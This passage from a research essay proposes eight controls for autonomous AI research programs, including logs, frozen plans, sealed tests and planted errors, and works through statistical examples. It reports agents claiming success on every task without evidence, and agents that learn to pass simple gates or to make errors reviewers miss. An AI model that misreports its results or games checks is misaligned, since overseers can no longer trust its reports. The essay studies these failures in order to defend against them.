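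These rules were only instructions. With a working control, the software would have rejected any split that put the same performance on both sides, and the program couldn't have read the reserved recordings until someone logged their release.

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Ruiying Chen, 2025) compared the two approaches on eight machine-learning tasks, using agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When prompts merely told the agents to reflect on and criticise their work, they claimed success on all eight tasks, with no evidence for any of the claims. Chen then added software that accepted a claim only if a logged run had finished and produced the required files. Two of the eight tasks still failed verification. With a second check, which reviewed the success criteria before any code ran, seven tasks passed and the check blocked the eighth. The checks added about 8% to the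 running time. The experiment used too few tasks, all simple, and too old a model to establish how often today's agents make false claims, but it does show that this kind of check can add little running time.

People also ignore rules that nobody enforces. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* cites a project that compared 67 trials in the top five medical journals with their protocols and found that the published outcomes differed from the planned ones in 58 trials.

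### What current systems leave out

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the builders of 24 research systems had disclosed:

| Disclosure | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Where people intervene | 88% |
| Code | 83% |
| Prompts | 71% |
| How the builders selected the reported result | 67% |
| Random seeds or a trace of the run | 38% |
| Any method for checking that a result is new | 38% |

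A reviewer could read the code of most systems but could retrace the run for only nine. These figures are rough because Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the code still works, and because a second coder, who saw only abstracts, agreed with the first on result selection in 60% of cases.

Nine of the systems use their results to decide what to do next. An outside measurement drove that decision in only one of them, CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that doesn't use a language model. The others relied on their own scores, or there was no evidence of how the feedback worked.

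Ding and colleagues also propose three disclosures that they didn't count: the source and tuning of the baseline, the reviewer's independence from the system under review, and a dated preregistration of the hypotheses.

### Eight rules

The rules below are in the order a program would need them. "Published" means someone has already proposed or used the rule, and "inferred" means it follows from the failures described so far.

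| Rule | Failure it addresses | Who enforces it | Main cost | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an append-only log that includes human interventions | Missing attempts and unexplained changes of direction | Logging software that neither agents nor staff can edit | Storage and some running time | Partly published: Ding and colleagues ask for traces and points of human involvement |
| Give exploration and confirmation separate budgets | Lucky leads reported as findings | The software that allocates computing | About a fifth more data in the example below | Partly published: Madras and colleagues split an agent's queries this way |
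| Freeze each confirmatory plan | Analyses chosen after seeing the results | A scoring server that refuses unplanned tests | Minutes of agent time and a human review | Published: Vaccaro, and Ding and colleagues |
| Set one error budget for the whole program | False positives that add up across agents and runs | The scoring server, within a total that the program's lead sets | Larger experiments | Inferred from published statistical methods |
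| Use a sealed test once, and let someone else hold it | Tuning to the test | The outside holder | A new test after each use | Hidden tests are published practice, the outside holder is inferred |
| Have a different model family, or people, replicate the result | Mistakes that copies of one model share | A team that gains nothing from a success | A second experiment with new code | Partly published: Ding and colleagues ask for an independent reviewer |
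| Keep a register of headlines, with reasons for changes and a list of dependent claims | Silent rewording, and work that still relies on a withdrawn claim | A named editor | Reruns of dependent work | Inferred |
| Plant errors | Not knowing how many errors reviewers miss | A small team that keeps the list secret | Reviewers' time | Published as a research idea by Bowkis and colleagues, routine use is inferred |

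The log has to cover people as well as agents. When Chanin edited his list of ideas between sprints, he changed what Claude tried next, and a reader couldn't tell why from a log of Claude's actions alone. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it, which will no longer match if that earlier entry is edited.

The program should also record where every file came from. Meiklejohn removed both failed attempts from the project folder, but 1,120 measurement files from them remained in shared storage. A later attempt loaded 131 of these files while calculating a threshold. Removing them hardly changed the results, but nobody could have known that in advance.

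### Confirming the 25 positives

In the 200-hypothesis run, the agent found 25 positive results, of which 16 were true and 9 false. The protocol treats all 25 as exploratory leads. The agent can use them freely to plan further experiments, but it can't report any of them as a finding.

The confirmatory stage works as follows:

1. The agent writes a plan for each of the 25 tests, and the server freezes the plans.
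2. The threshold for each test is 0.05/25 = 0.002, so the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5% even if all 25 ideas are useless.
3. The agent collects new data, with enough of it to give each test a power of 0.7.
4. The server runs each planned test once and publishes all 25 results.

On average, 16 × 0.7 ≈ 11 true hypotheses pass the retest, along with 9 × 0.002 ≈ 0.02 false ones. The share of positives that are false therefore falls from 36% to an expected value of about one in 600.

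The retests add about a fifth to the data the run needs. A test with a threshold of 0.002 and a power of 0.7 needs about 1.7 times as much data as one of the original tests, so the 25 retests together need as much as 42 original tests. The program loses about five true effects at this power, but it could recover some of them with more data. At a power of 0.9, about 14 true effects would pass, and the run and the retests together would use as much data as 261 original tests. Applying a Bonferroni correction to all 200 hypotheses from the start would find 16 true effects but need as much data as about 520 original tests.

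The agent should base its sample size on the smallest effect that would matter in practice rather than on the effects from the first stage, which are probably inflated.

The plan also has to define technical failures, such as a crash or missing data, and someone who hasn't seen the result should decide whether one occurred. Otherwise an agent could blame each disappointing retest on a technical failure and run it again.

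A program will go through this stage many times. If it runs ten batches with a 5% chance of a false positive in each, the chance of at least one can reach 40%. Limiting that chance to 5% for the whole program would allow each batch 0.5%, which lowers the threshold in the example to 0.0002 and requires about 40% more data per test. The stricter threshold is reasonable for claims in a safety assessment. For a list of published findings, controlling the false discovery rate requires less data and is usually enough.

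### A flawed measure passes the same retest

All of this assumes the tests measure the right thing. Suppose the 200 hypotheses were about honesty and an AI judge scored the answers. The judge tends to rate longer answers as more honest, and 3 of the 16 "true" methods make the answers longer but no more honest. These 3 do raise the score, so they pass the retest as often as the other 13.

| | Before the retest | After the retest |
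|---|---|---|
| Methods that improve honesty | 13 | 9.1 |
| Methods that only lengthen answers | 3 | 2.1 |
| False positives from chance | 9 | 0.02 |
| **Share of claims about honesty that are wrong** | **48%** | **19%** |

The retest has removed nearly all the errors caused by chance but none of those caused by the judge. With more data, all 16 methods would pass, and 3 of the 16 claims, or 19%, would still be wrong. The p-values would be even smaller, so the wrong claims would look more convincing.

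To find this error, someone has to test the judge. They could pad honest and dishonest answers with harmless filler and see whether the scores rise, or compare answers of equal length. They could also repeat the experiment with a measure that is unlikely to have the same flaw. The plan should require at least one such check before the program presents any honesty claim as a main finding.

Meiklejohn ran into a similar problem after fixing the earlier ones. In *The Machine in the Lab*, Meiklejohn reports that a later version of the program accepted a wrong interpretation of the audio even though every check in its review system passed.

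### A test that someone else holds

An outside holder would keep the sealed test on its own machines, run the finished method there, and return only a pass or fail result. Anthropic's August program came fairly close to this, but the researchers who ran it also had the hidden scores and used them to choose among the leading methods.

The holder also needs a supply of new tests, because a test that has guided an adjustment can't confirm that the adjustment worked.

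Some of the safest test data is created after the method is fixed. On 13 August, Meiklejohn's song guesser was tested on a concert that took place after its development. It produced the right song at least once for 10 of 12 performances, but wrongly switched songs three times. The surviving record is too incomplete to calculate overall accuracy. If privacy rules allow, a developer could similarly test a method on conversations that users have after the program freezes it.

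### Trying to break the claim

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes a "falsification-first standard" for claims that agents draw from existing data. Under this standard, a result is incomplete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. Agents would look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to make the claim fail. Publishers would require a runnable analysis package, and reviewers would have their own agents examine it.

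The argument rests mainly on how much time and effort a check takes. Scientists have always known they should try to refute their own claims, but another check took time they could have spent on another paper. An agent that produces analyses with almost no effort can attempt refutations just as easily, so researchers have less excuse for leaving them out.

To show why the standard is needed, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods:

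| | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looking for a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Agent looking for no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The numbers are compatible, although Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting. The second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was just too imprecise to detect such a small effect. This exposes a weakness in the proposed standard, because a critic can appear to refute a true claim by running a weak test. A critic can also succeed by running many tests, because a true claim that faces 20 independent checks at the 5% level will probably fail at least one by chance.

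Refutations therefore need rules too. Before running a check, the critic should state which result would count against the claim and how likely the check is to detect a real problem. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system that already does some of this. It designs a sequence of falsification tests and combines the results as e-values, so that a false hypothesis rarely passes by chance. But it works only on existing databases, and Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments as well. Alignment agents are well placed to do this because they can usually query the model again.

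Fa and Culjak would let the agent that wrote the analysis also critique it. That first step takes little effort, but a model from a second family should repeat the critique. The replicating team should start from the claim and the plan and write its own code. If it reuses the original judge, it will wrongly confirm the three methods that only lengthen answers.

### The headline register

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, observe that in current systems "pilot signals become broad claims". A register makes this harder by giving each headline an entry that contains:

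- the exact claim, including the models and measures it covers;
- its status: exploratory, confirmed or replicated;
- links to the frozen plan and to every attempt in the log;
- the claims and experiments that depend on it;
- each change of wording, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it.

The reason a headline changed matters because new data, a bug, and a decision to word it more carefully call for different responses. With such a register, readers could have learned from a single line why Anthropic changed the title of its August report.

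People use the list of dependent claims to find what else to fix. If the editor withdraws a claim, the software marks everything that relied on it as unsupported until someone reruns or removes that work. In Meiklejohn's second attempt, the ninety-second shortcut spread into analyses, figures, two draft blog posts and listening exercises before anyone stopped the work.

This rule could take the most resources to follow because of the reruns, although the error is what makes them necessary. Without the register, a program would avoid the reruns only by continuing to rely on the withdrawn claim.

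### Planted errors

A program can follow all of these rules without measuring how many errors its reviewers miss. Medical researchers measured this for human reviewers by adding nine major errors to each of three papers on clinical trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers took part, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 errors per paper. The average reviewer thus caught about 30%. Three such reviewers would together catch 66% if their misses were independent, but only 30% if they all missed the same errors.

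Independent reviews may be easier to get from AI than expected. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that different language models caught quite different ones. The first set of errors was too easy to catch, so the test had to include subtler ones, such as deleting the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise for alignment research in which a red team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team would look for them with the help of other agents. This would show which kinds of error the blue team misses and which review methods work best.

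Earlier tests suggest several details to get right:

- **Include clean copies.** *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has reviewers read one clean and three altered versions of each paper. Without the clean version, a reviewer that flags everything would get a perfect score.
- **Vary the difficulty and keep errors sparse.** The same benchmark grades its errors as subtle, clear or blatant and puts only about four in each altered copy.
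- **Use more than one source of errors.** In *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 planted errors, those written by GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The catch rate therefore depends partly on who planted the errors.
- **Add real ones.** *Tampered ML* (2026) mentions a benchmark called SPOT that uses errors from published papers with corrections or retractions.

A program should plant errors in copies of finished logs and reports, because a false result in a live run could mislead later experiments. It should plant many, because a small number gives an imprecise estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. Their estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 36% to 81%. If they also found six real errors, the total number of real errors could be about 7 to 17, and allowing for chance in the six would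 widen that range. If they had caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the range would be about 9 to 12 before the same allowance.

### A place to publish the checks

Replications and reports of failed methods also need a place to be published. The Alignment Journal, which is new and peer-reviewed, began inviting selected submissions in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It welcomes negative results, including refutations of published work. If a paper's code or data is missing, its reviewers should warn readers in a note.

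However, the journal will probably not publish most of what a program like Anthropic's produces. It is meant for claims that would still matter without any particular model or benchmark, and it rejects benchmark papers and training techniques supported mainly by their performance. A failed retest of one method on one model would rarely qualify, so developers would have to publish such results themselves. A public headline register would be a natural place for them.

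The Alignment Journal's plans for review are more widely useful. Reviewers write a public abstract that sets out a paper's strengths and caveats, and the journal expects to pay each of them roughly $500 to $2,000. It considers about $3,000 per paper reasonable for expert review, which would add between 1.5% and 6% to the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical US research paper costs to produce.

### Matching the rules to the use

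Applying all eight rules to every experiment would waste most of the effort. How strict a program should be depends on what a mistake would cost:

| Use of the result | What the program needs first | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiment | A log entry and a check that the code ran | Usually one more experiment |
| Publishing | Also a frozen plan, a retest on new data, a sealed test, a count of all attempts and a register entry | Other researchers' time, and later work built on the claim |
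| Supporting deployment | Also a second measure, independent replication, attempts at refutation, a program-wide error budget and a recent catch rate for the reviewers | Possibly the release of a misaligned model |

The 25 leads in the example already qualify for the first use, even though 36% of them are false. About 11 would qualify for publication if they also passed the sealed test. The number that could support deployment depends on whether anyone finds the fault in the judge.

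The table applies to reassuring results. Evidence that a model is dangerous should reach the people deciding on deployment even while it is exploratory, clearly labeled as such. A program should also watch for results that change category without anyone deciding they should. For example, an exploratory finding may start as a reason to run another experiment, then appear in a summary, and finally in a safety assessment. The status field in the register is meant to prevent this.

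### Cost, speed and formal compliance

Computing is a modest part of the cost for methods that are quick to test. The retests add a fifth in the example, and checking that runs finished added 8% in Chen's experiment. Replicating long training runs would cost far more, so a program may have to reserve it for claims that affect deployment.

Expert time is scarcer. AI reviewers can do some of the reviewing. The Alignment Journal describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which 22,977 submissions each received an AI review for less than $1. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, but 49.4% of the reviewers said the AI had missed things that people would catch. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could also save reading time by periodically condensing a large body of research into a few new, informative results. Another agent would then try to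 predict the original conclusions from those results, and its accuracy would show how much the condensed version had kept.

Random audits also use expert time efficiently. If people examine a random 10% of all claims and 20 of the claims are faulty, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Finding one won't correct the rest of the record, but it gives the program a reason to look further. Because the selection is random, nobody can tell in advance which claims will escape review.

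The rules needn't slow exploration much, because agents can start the next search while the server confirms results from the last one. Some controls save time. Meiklejohn's second attempt ran from 30 April to 6 May before it was abandoned, and a program that compared the code with the written method could have stopped it at the first implementation. Confirmation delays publication and deployment, and a developer racing competitors will be tempted to skip it. Skipping it quietly is harder if an outside party holds the sealed test.

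The hardest objection to answer is that agents will learn to satisfy the rules without serving their purpose. Simple gates make this easy. For example, the sample contract in the EviBound paper accepts any validation loss between 0 and 5, so a badly trained model could pass. Tests that use planted errors can also be gamed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which automatically inserts contradictions into papers, acknowledges that its benchmark isn't fully resistant to adversarial exploitation.

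A program can make formal compliance less rewarding by changing the planted errors regularly, keeping some checks secret, and letting human auditors ask questions that aren't on any checklist. It should also keep the results of these checks out of the agents' training. If agents were trained on the results, they could learn to make the kinds of mistake that reviewers miss. Reviewers could then catch fewer of the new mistakes even while their catch rate on old planted errors stayed high.
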